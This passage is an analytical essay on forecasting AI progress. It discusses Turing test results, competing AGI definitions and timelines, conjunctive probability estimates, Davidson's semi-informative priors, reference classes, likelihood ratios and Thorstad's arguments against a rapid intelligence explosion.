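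The time limit probably doesn't explain the difference. When Jones and Bergen made every game last fifteen minutes, interrogators still identified Llama only 44% of the time and GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, only 41%. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant link between a game's length and the interrogator's accuracy. But they used an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, and told it to answer in formal language of up to two sentences. Their result shows that it could not pass with those instructions, but is only weak evidence about its successors.

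So Turing was right about the direction but wrong about the date. If the first sound evidence came in March 2025, his prediction took about seventy-five years to come true instead of fifty. He was only fourteen years out if we count a 2014 public contest, whose organisers announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed because it had met the 70% figure. Temtsin and colleagues object that Turing offered the figure as a prediction, never as a pass mark. This is a good reason to deny that the chatbot could think, but the figure is still what we need to score his prediction. Turing also misjudged the storage required. He expected about a billion binary digits to be enough, while the version of Llama in the experiments contains 405 billion numbers.

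Turing gave a much later date for a harder test. In a BBC discussion in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a test with no questions barred, and Turing answered that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. If the fifteen-minute games are a fair version of that test, he was too cautious by more than a quarter of a century. Anyone who sides with Temtsin and colleagues will say the question is still open. Turing was therefore too early on one definition and perhaps too late on another, so a critic who quoted only one forecast could make him look like either an enthusiast or a sceptic.

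### Direction, speed and scale

"AI will transform everything soon" combines the three claims that Williams separates, about the automation of AI research, superintelligence and the transformation of society. Each needs its own event, date and test.

Few people still dispute the direction of the first claim. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts the strength of the feedback. He calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, though he still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology. He and a believer in an intelligence explosion would both answer yes to "Will AI speed up AI research?", so their answers to that question would not show where they disagree. They would disagree about whether progress will keep accelerating without a matching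 increase in money, staff and computing power.

AI doing the work is also different from AI being in charge of it. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but is writing for himself, points out that people in the field have long used AI to improve AI. He wants laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight, but he thinks debates about self-improvement often confuse the two. Anyone who forecasts that AI will "automate AI research" should therefore specify whether people will still choose the projects and approve the results.

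On superintelligence, Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. Pinker had objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He argued that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander is right that his argument doesn't need intelligence to be a single quantity, because a system could overtake people at one task after another. But he gives no date and assumes that improvement will not level off before the human level. Pinker's objection is stronger against claims about how much a superintelligence could do, such as work out a new medicine without waiting for trials.

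The third claim depends on people and institutions as well as machines. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that transformation will take decades, because inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds. The paper counts electricity and the internet as "normal" in this sense, so it is not predicting that AI will matter little. It presents slow change as the median outcome and puts no probabilities on it. Readers can test this view against a faster one by measuring adoption. If a new AI ability spread through hospitals, courts and factories within a year or two of its invention, that would be strong evidence against the paper's view.

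Williams calls his own doubts about speed and scale "responsible AI scepticism". They rest partly on a low prior, since the three claims together predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, and such transformations rarely happen. A responsible sceptic can hold that self-improvement will be slower than its proponents expect, that superintelligence will be less powerful and more uneven across tasks, and that society will change more gradually.

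He is just as clear that this scepticism doesn't cover dismissing current systems as fancy autocomplete, denying that AI can do things it already does or is clearly on course to do, or confidently announcing that current methods are about to stall. It also doesn't cover assuming that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce even in principle. He thinks even the best sceptical arguments don't refute the direction of any of the three claims.

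This division is fair, but a forecast can be right about direction and still be of little use. If a forecaster predicts superintelligence in 2028 and it arrives in 2090, the direction was correct, yet anyone who left a career or emptied a pension because of the forecast made a serious mistake. A sceptic who wins the argument about 2028 has shown only that superintelligence will come later than that. Sceptics should give a date too, because a delay of five years would leave governments with almost the same problem.

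### How definitions move dates

*Quickly, There's No Time* points out that when people discuss when "AGI" will arrive, "different people are talking about different things." The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) is an AI that can fully automate AI research, and a *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) equals or beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, a little lower than the project's estimate.

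The forecasting website Metaculus has questions about two kinds of AI. Its "weakly general AI" is a single system that can pass a Turing test, solve puzzles about the meaning of ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn to play an old video game. Its "first general AI system" must also pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, and assemble a model car from written instructions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, uses a definition that is harder to meet in another way. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, AGI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

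*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, compares two more definitions from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Respondents estimated when machines would meet each definition, the first by outperforming people at every task and the second by being able to automate all labour.

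| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can fully automate AI research | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
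| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Most of these rows differ in who answered and when, as well as in the definition, so the gap between 2027 and 2050 is partly a real disagreement about AI. The two Metaculus rows come from the same month, and the harder definition adds about four years. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median chance of that was 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, and the date at which it reaches 50% is later than 2050.

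The 69-year gap between the researchers' two answers is harder to explain. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to deployment, since automating labour requires businesses to use the machines. But for both questions, the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. Machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the two dates should have been close. More likely, respondents think of different things when they read "every task" and "all occupations". Sarma and colleagues report that changes in framing can move answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. A median from such a survey is therefore a weak basis for choosing between, say, 2040 and 2050.

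Agreeing on terms would not end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They also suggest tests that avoid the word AGI. For example, they say planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first test can almost be checked as written, but the second needs a definition of "substantially" and a way to measure a share of research.

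### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is one detailed story of how the future could go, while a forecast gives a probability for an event. *AI 2027* is mainly a scenario. Scott Alexander, one of its co-authors, explained its purpose in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said people hear company leaders promise AGI in three years and find it absurd, because the chatbots they know can do so little. He and his co-authors set out to supply the missing steps month by month. He called this the easy part and added, "The hard part is we also want to be right." He also thought such forecasts usually end in total humiliation, when everything goes differently.

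Critics such as Pinker have mostly read the story as a prediction. The authors encouraged this reading by calling 2027 their most likely year, but a most likely year can still be improbable. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% over later years and never. 2027 is the most likely year, yet the forecaster gives an 82% chance that the event won't happen then, and the median is the end of 2029. If 2027 passes without the event, that is only weak evidence against the forecast. But the authors' defenders can't use this reply for every detail, because nobody can test a story that its authors treat as a forecast when events match it and as an illustration when they don't.

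A scenario can be useful even if it is improbable. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with military contingency plans. Defence planners pick cases that are plausible, serious and demanding, and decide how to respond without waiting to agree on how probable an attack is. Detail helps here because it shows officials which decisions would come first and who would have to make them.

Each detail added to a forecast makes it less likely to come true, because it rules out some of the ways the broader claim could happen. The chance that an AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons can't be higher than the chance that an AI kills almost everyone, by any means, in any year. But a detailed story often feels more convincing than a bare claim, because the reader can picture each event leading to the next. It helps to identify the few events that the story's conclusion needs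 and give a probability for those.

### The opposite error

A forecast with many necessary steps is less likely than any one of them. If ten steps must all succeed, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of the whole is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. At 90% each, it is about 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

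Their target was demanding. People would have to be able to train the AI quickly and affordably to do nearly all valuable work, at roughly human cost or less, and it would have to be in use on a large scale. An AI that surpassed every human but cost too much to run would not count. They chose ten steps, each with a probability that assumes success in the earlier ones:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
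|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
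| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The third step lowers the final probability the most. The authors estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve at most about 100-fold within fifteen years. They allowed that an AGI might need far less computation than a brain does, or far more, and combined the two estimates to get 16%. Their method is useful because a critic can dispute one number and see how much the final answer changes. For example, raising 16% to 80% would raise the final answer from 0.4% to 2%.

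The usual objection is that anyone can reach a low number by listing enough steps, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise it themselves. They write that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say a forecaster can go wrong by overlooking other routes to the same result, or by forgetting that each probability must assume the earlier steps succeeded. They believe they avoided both mistakes. Their steps don't depend on any particular algorithm, and they adjusted their probabilities for a world on the way to AGI, where they expect much faster construction of chip factories but higher risks of war and regulation.

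The second mistake is hard to avoid, because the same unknown fact can affect many steps at once. Suppose that AI development will turn out to be either easy, with a 95% chance of success at every step, or hard, with a 65% chance, and that the two are equally likely. Each step then has an 80% chance overall, and someone who multiplied ten of those would get 11%. But the chance of ten successes is about 60% if development is easy and about 1% if it is hard, so the true chance is the average of the two, about 31%. Success in nine steps would be strong evidence that development is easy, which would raise the chance of the tenth to 94%. People who estimate each step separately tend to miss this. With AI in particular, early successes could make later ones more likely, because an AI that had passed the first two steps could help engineers with chips and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered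 such help but doubted that it would speed up hardware much, and their whole estimate depends heavily on that doubt.

Some steps may also be unnecessary for the forecast being judged. An AI could automate AI research without cheap robots, and a laboratory might pay far more than $25 an hour for it. The 0.4% estimate therefore doesn't rebut a prediction of superhuman AI researchers in 2027, and the people who made it, one of whom worked at OpenAI, expected "stunning advancements" before 2043. Wars and depressions can delay a technology without stopping it, so they matter much less if the earlier steps would have finished by 2032 than if they would have finished in 2042.

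The same arithmetic can also produce a high number. Someone could list ten independent routes to transformative AI, give each an 80% chance of failing, and conclude that there is an 11% chance that all of them fail and an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. This has the same flaws, but here they inflate the estimate, since the routes probably share obstacles and may not be separate. When a forecast comes from a long chain of steps, a reader can check it by regrouping them into two or three larger steps and estimating those directly. If the answer changes from 0.4% to 10%, at least one set of estimates is wrong, and comparing the two should show which steps are responsible.

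## Choosing a starting probability

People often reject a forecast of rapid AI change because it sounds too wild to believe, before they have found any flaw in it. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky tried to work out what could justify that reaction. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and had at first reacted the same way. He suggests that people who find a claim too wild usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it very improbable. If a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, a listener who knows nothing about the company can still reason that there may be millions of start-ups and almost none become Google. That gives the listener a low starting probability, or prior, and the founder has to show what makes her company different.

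Karnofsky forecast when AI would be able to do essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He then looked for simple comparisons that would make those figures seem far too high. The main ones were the number of centuries in history, how long people have tried to build AI, the record of economic growth, and earlier hype about AI.

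### One century among many

Karnofsky also gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century of all, because AI could determine who or what runs a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. Humanity has existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If its future is as long as its past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and a century picked at random has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

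Karnofsky replies that ours is not a random century. For most of the past there were few people and technology barely advanced. He thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will launch a lasting galactic civilisation within the next 10,000 years, or about 1 in 1,000 per century. He admits that his forecast is still about a hundred times higher than this. To close the gap, he adds that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that AI research began less than a century ago.

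Karnofsky's point about growth doesn't help him much. An unusual century is a more likely date for transformative AI only if the unusual feature makes AI more likely. He estimates that growth at today's rate could last for up to 80 more centuries, and AI could arrive in any of them. The recent start of AI research is a much better reason to give this century a higher probability, since people are far more likely to build a technology when they are trying to.

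Most forecasts of rapid AI change don't depend on this argument. Someone can expect AI to take over AI research by 2030 without claiming that no later century will matter more.

### Counting years of effort

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Once a year she learns how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He works out what probability she should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

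He starts from a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely beforehand. The probability that the sun rises tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if you had added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. By 2020, people had tried and failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

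These figures are too high because Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first trial. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), by the research group Epoch AI, explains that under this rule the scientists at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten.

Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, *f*. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/f + n). The chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is:

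m / (1/f + n − 1 + m)

The derivation starts by multiplying the chances of failing in each of those years. The first is (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n), the next is (1/f + n)/(1/f + n + 1), and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n − 1 + m) as the chance of failing in every year. Subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

Davidson's best guess for *f* was 1/300. For the sixteen years from 2020, the formula gives 16/(300 + 64 − 1 + 16), or 4.2%. Six of those years have now passed without AGI, so for the ten years from 2026 it gives 10/(300 + 70 − 1 + 10), or 2.6%. Other values of *f* give quite different answers:

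| First-year chance | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years of effort | Chance in the ten years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.3% |

The choice of *f* therefore matters most, and Davidson calls all his arguments for it fairly weak. He gives the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years, but he picked them because they succeeded. After allowing for that bias, he settles on a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives his value of 1/300. He also considers how often transformative technologies appear, which suggests a value below 1/130. Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures each year, but he doubts that AGI is much like a conjecture.

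The formula also helps answer the common objection that people have tried to build AGI for decades and always failed. If *f* is 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone whose estimate for 2036 is well below 5% must therefore think that a reasonable person in 1956 would have expected AGI to take centuries, because the failures so far can't be the main reason for such a low estimate.

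#### Effort instead of years

Years are a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total work AI researchers have ever done as one trial. He took 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, as the normal growth of a research field. Judging by the number of published papers, AI research was growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, each calendar year counts as about two and a half normal years. The 64 years of failure count as about 159, and the 16 years ahead count as about 40. The formula then gives 40/(300 + 159 − 1 + 40), or 8%, almost twice the earlier answer.

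The answer rises even though this adds failures as well as opportunities, because the 300 doesn't change. The 300 makes up most of the denominator, so multiplying both *n* and *m* by two and a half increases the numerator by a much larger factor than the denominator.

The computation that developers use to train their largest systems has grown faster still. The price of a calculation fell about a hundred-billion-fold between 1956 and 2020, while spending rose. When Davidson counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation as a trial, his estimate rose to about 15% by 2036. Part of that rise comes from giving half the weight to a late starting date, on the grounds that failures with very weak computers are little evidence about what powerful ones can do.

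His final estimate gives equal weight to years, researchers and computation, and starts with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

#### What the method leaves out

A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong called the method useless because there was never a clear-cut "first trial" at AGI whose probability anyone could estimate. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, but a field that has already solved many parts of the problem might finish it in any given year. Davidson tested this by dividing AGI into independent parts that researchers must all complete, while keeping the chance of success in the first century at about 25%. The chance of success by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred,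 because success became less likely in the early decades and more likely later. So the unrealistic first trial doesn't make his answer too high if 25% is about right.

A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should apply to other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading or stopping people from ageing. This is a good check, because if scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and the method predicts several successes every decade, then *f* is too high. Davidson used this argument himself to keep *f* below about 1/100.

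A more important limitation is that the method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. Its estimate for 2026 would be the same whether the best system could only play chess or could do every job but one. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the systems of the time were so far from AGI. The omission makes his figure suitable as a prior, since a reader can take account of the evidence of progress afterwards. But the 15% based on computation already includes the growth of computation, so someone who starts from it shouldn't count that growth again.

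### Which past cases to compare

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to get a base rate. AI belongs to many such sets, and people who disagree about its future often start from different ones.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* compares fears about AI with earlier predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. Such predictions first became popular after the First World War, when writers argued that weapons would keep getting more powerful until nothing survived. Predictions about nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming followed, and civilisation is still here. The essay acknowledges that each prediction must still be judged on its own reasoning.

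This record is a reason to start with a low probability of catastrophe. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will advance quickly, because some of the people who wrongly predicted catastrophe were right about the technology. Between the world wars, for example, people correctly predicted that bombers would attack cities indiscriminately, but were wrong to think this would end civilisation. The record is also biased, because if any of these predicted catastrophes had happened, there might be no one alive to include it.

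#### Earlier AI booms

Sceptics also point out that enthusiasts have promised human-level AI before. Karnofsky relies on a history that his own foundation produced, according to which optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failure. AI boomed again in the early 1980s, but mostly in "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks. Karnofsky concludes that there has been one period of excessive forecasts, rather than a long series of them, and that it doesn't justify a very low prior.

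He is right that people exaggerate the number of false alarms, but the one clear case is still a failure, and leading researchers were among the optimists. The historian was also unsure whether the critics at the time would have persuaded him.

The result of this comparison also depends heavily on what one counts as a trial. If each boom is a trial and two have failed, Laplace's rule gives the present one a 1 in 4 chance of success. If only the first was a real attempt at human-level AI, the chance is 1 in 3. Most people who mention past hype want a much lower figure. They have good reason to distrust both figures, because with so few cases the result comes mainly from the 50% chance that Laplace assumed at the start. But one or two failed booms are also too few to show that the present one is almost certain to fail.

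#### Electricity and the internet

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses electricity and the internet as precedents for AI and argues against treating it as something like a separate species. According to Prospect, Narayanan expects AI to be just as transformative, but such a transformation can take decades. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, and electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920.

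In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming to show which stages take time as a technology goes from invention to widespread use. Language models are the invention, and a code editor that uses them is a product. Early adopters have begun to make simple apps with such products. In the last stage, people would change their habits to take advantage of the technology, perhaps by having software made for each individual. He sees a large gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

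In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they found it strange that some readers came round to their view because GPT-5 had disappointed them. A theory about how slowly societies adopt inventions shouldn't depend on the quality of one model. An unexpectedly good model would likewise be only weak evidence against it.

Their critics dispute the comparison itself. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) sees the fundamental question as whether AI is normal.

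The best reason to think that AI isn't a normal technology is that it might be able to do the research that improves it, which electricity could not. If AI can also develop products and fit them into businesses, some of the delays that held back electricity will shrink, but others will not, such as the time it takes to build factories, run medical trials or pass laws. The comparison with electricity is therefore strong evidence about how quickly AI will transform society. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do AI research, which a few laboratories could automate without waiting for anyone else to change.

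#### Past accelerations of growth

The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries. Economists who discuss "explosive growth" usually mean more than 30% a year. At 3% the economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% it doubles in less than three. Nothing like that has happened in those two centuries, and Karnofsky says this makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

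Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly sped up. Karnofsky cites a model that extends the whole record forward and reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. It is based on a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology supports more people.

This projection faces good objections. Scholars disagree about whether growth has sped up continuously or has jumped a few times between steady rates. The model's author warns that it can't fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution, and that it only adds "plausibility to an upswing". The loop has also weakened because people have had fewer children as they have become richer. AI might restore the loop by doing the work that those extra people would have done, but it would be circular to assume this in a projection used to forecast AI.

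### Using several comparisons at once

Someone who looks only at the last two centuries of growth will think transformative AI within a decade is almost impossible, while someone who treats each AI boom as a trial may give it a 1 in 4 chance. Neither has considered how current systems work. Relying on one comparison is therefore risky, especially if the person choosing it already knows which answer it will give.

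Davidson recommends listing several reference classes, getting an estimate from each, and weighting the estimates by how relevant each class is. The table below applies this method to the probability of AGI in the ten years from 2026. The weights are only an example.

| Comparison | Chance | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two transformative developments in 10,000 years of civilisation | 0.2% | 30% | 0.06% |
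| Ambitious research, by years of effort | 2.6% | 30% | 0.78% |
| Ambitious research, by the work of researchers | 5% | 20% | 1.00% |
| Two transformative developments, allowing for faster technological progress today | 7% at most | 15% | 1.05% |
| Third AI boom after two failures | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Weighted average | | | 4.1% |

The 0.2% and the 7% are both based on the same two developments, presumably farming and industry. The 0.2% comes from assuming that a year in the Stone Age was as likely to produce a transformative technology as a year today. Davidson instead made the chance proportional to each year's technological progress, which gives up to 1 in 130 a year, or about 7% a decade.

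The comparison with the smallest weight contributes the most. In a weighted average, one very low estimate can't bring the answer close to zero unless the reader is almost sure that it comes from the right comparison. To get below 1% here, a reader would have to raise the first row's weight from 30% to about 86%, keeping the other weights in proportion. A high estimate also has limited influence. Even if the 25% had been 100%, it would have added only 5 points at that weight.

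The weights should also change as time passes. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to two methods, the first predicting a 50% chance of AGI by 2020 and the second a 10% chance. The probability that AGI would not arrive by then was 50% under the first method and 90% under the second. It did not arrive, so the weights should move from 50:50 to 50:90, or about 36% and 64%. Davidson updates the weights of all his methods this way, which lowers the most aggressive estimates.

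Averaging the table's rows makes sense only if they all describe the same event. Electricity is missing from the table because it shows how long a society takes to use an invention, not when the invention will arrive. A reader who wants a probability for the transformation of society can first estimate the chance that AI will be capable enough, then use cases like electricity to estimate how long society will take to use it.

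### How much evidence is extraordinary

Carl Sagan's saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence has a precise meaning in terms of odds. The lower the prior, the larger the likelihood ratio needed to reach a given probability:

| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6% (*f* = 1/100) | 1.9 | 17 |
| 2.6% (*f* = 1/300) | 4.1 | 37 |
| 0.9% (*f* = 1/1000) | 12 | 107 |
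| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.1 million | 10 million |

With Davidson's prior, a forecaster needs only modest evidence to claim a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, but strong evidence to claim that AGI by then is more likely than not. Someone who asks for "extraordinary evidence" without giving a prior could mean a ratio of 10 or of 10 million.

Ordinary observations can provide strong evidence. Four independent observations that are each three times as likely if a forecast is true as if it is false have a combined likelihood ratio of 81. Even a single newspaper report can have an enormous ratio. The chance that a lottery will draw a particular six numbers out of 49 is about 1 in 14 million, yet people believe a newspaper that reports those numbers, because it would almost never print them if they had not been drawn.

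Karnofsky overstated what these priors show in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, which Cowen published in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. He wrote that comparisons such as Davidson's mainly rebut the idea of "a giant burden of proof", which is fair. But he also wrote that he didn't see how anybody could put transformative AI this century much below one in three. Davidson's figure for AGI by 2100 was 20%, and his low estimate was 5%. Raising 20% to one in three takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, which expert surveys or estimates of the necessary computation might provide. Raising 5% to one in three takes a ratio of 9.5, and a careful person could doubt that the evidence of 2021 was that strong.

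### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks one forecast of rapid AI change does need extraordinary evidence: that AI will improve itself until, within months or years, it is many times more intelligent than any human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Harris summarises on the Effective Altruism Forum, he considers this unlikely unless stronger evidence emerges, and expects several things to slow self-improvement.

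One limit on rapid progress is that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a regular pace only by spending vastly more on research, and by one estimate the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Bottlenecks are another limit. If AI did half of a project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would still take half as long. Energy, money and the laws of physics set further limits.

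Thorstad also argues that better hardware brings only limited gains in intelligence. He cites research on specific tasks, including chess, protein folding and weather forecasting, where exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement. He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but computers have not become 33 million times more intelligent. That comparison is weak because intelligence has no agreed unit.

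Thorstad then examines two arguments for a singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person, yet helped to invent the computer. Thorstad answers that this shows at most that the rule held at one point, while a singularity requires it to keep holding as intelligence increases. Nick Bostrom argued that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, so more intelligent designers would make progress faster and faster. In fact, the effort grew enormously over that period, so this history supports Thorstad's view.

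#### Whether feedback can outrun diminishing returns

Several readers of Harris's summary disagreed. One cited work by the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who found that growth can keep accelerating even when ideas get harder to find. An equation by the economist Charles Jones, which Davidson also uses, helps to show why:

growth rate of technology = δ × L × A^(φ − 1)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The number φ measures how existing technology affects further research. If φ is less than 1, as the historical evidence suggests, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, which is Thorstad's point about ideas.

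But if AI systems can do research, L could grow, since better technology could pay for more of them and make each one cheaper to run. If L grows in proportion to A^k, the growth rate is proportional to A^(k + φ − 1), so growth speeds up if k is greater than 1 − φ and slows down if k is smaller. If φ is −1, for example, each doubling of technology would have to more than quadruple the number of AI researchers for growth to speed up. Diminishing returns therefore make a runaway process harder but don't rule it out. Naam tried to measure this balance and calculated that the feedback is still five to ten times too weak.

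A defender of the paper replied that it never presented diminishing returns as decisive, only as one of several reasons for doubt, and that believers must supply an argument strong enough to outweigh those reasons. He also distinguished accelerated growth from accelerating growth. An economy whose growth jumps from 2% to 20% a year and stays there has changed enormously, but a singularity requires a growth rate that keeps rising.

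Other readers thought that Thorstad exaggerated bottlenecks, because developers can often replace one input with another. If they run short of data, they can look for algorithms that need less of it. One reader asked what evidence, other than a singularity itself, would convince Thorstad. Going by the equation, if progress sped up as AI did more and more of the research, while spending on people and computers stayed about the same, that would be evidence that the feedback was strong enough.

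Thorstad's arguments are stronger than those of Chalmers and Bostrom, and they justify a low prior for the singularity as he defines it. They are much weaker grounds for doubting the forecast that AI will automate AI research within a few years. That could happen and make progress several times faster, even if diminishing returns then brought progress back to a steady pace.

### Waiting until the capability is near

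Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, instead puts the burden of proof on those who expect superintelligence. He was responding to an interview in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why superintelligence would kill us without explaining how anyone would build it. Newport compares this to lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, when the audience would want to know why the speaker thought anyone was about to clone one. He says that believers fall back on the idea that AI will build better AI, but that nobody knows how to make current systems anywhere near capable of that. He will worry about containing superintelligence once someone convinces him that it is close.

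Newport is right that a forecaster should be able to describe a route. But the lack of a known route is only evidence that a technology is far off, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often technologies arrive without one. Suppose that 90% of technologies more than twenty years away have no known route, as do 30% of those that will arrive sooner. The lack of a route is then three times as likely if the technology is more than twenty years away. Someone who began with a 50% probability of arrival within twenty years should lower it to 25%, which is still too high to ignore.

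A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models made a related objection in the comments. He doesn't expect superintelligence within five years either, but he thinks anyone who gives a 95% chance that it is more than twenty years away is far too confident, because new approaches to AI can appear and mature within that time, as they have since 2005. In his version of the analogy, tens of thousands of experts are spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, enthusiasts expect success in five years and sceptics in fifteen, and some founders of the field fear it will wipe out humanity. He thinks a talk about fences would then be quite reasonable. Another commenter answered that such expert guesses have a poor record, citing self-driving cars and fusion power.

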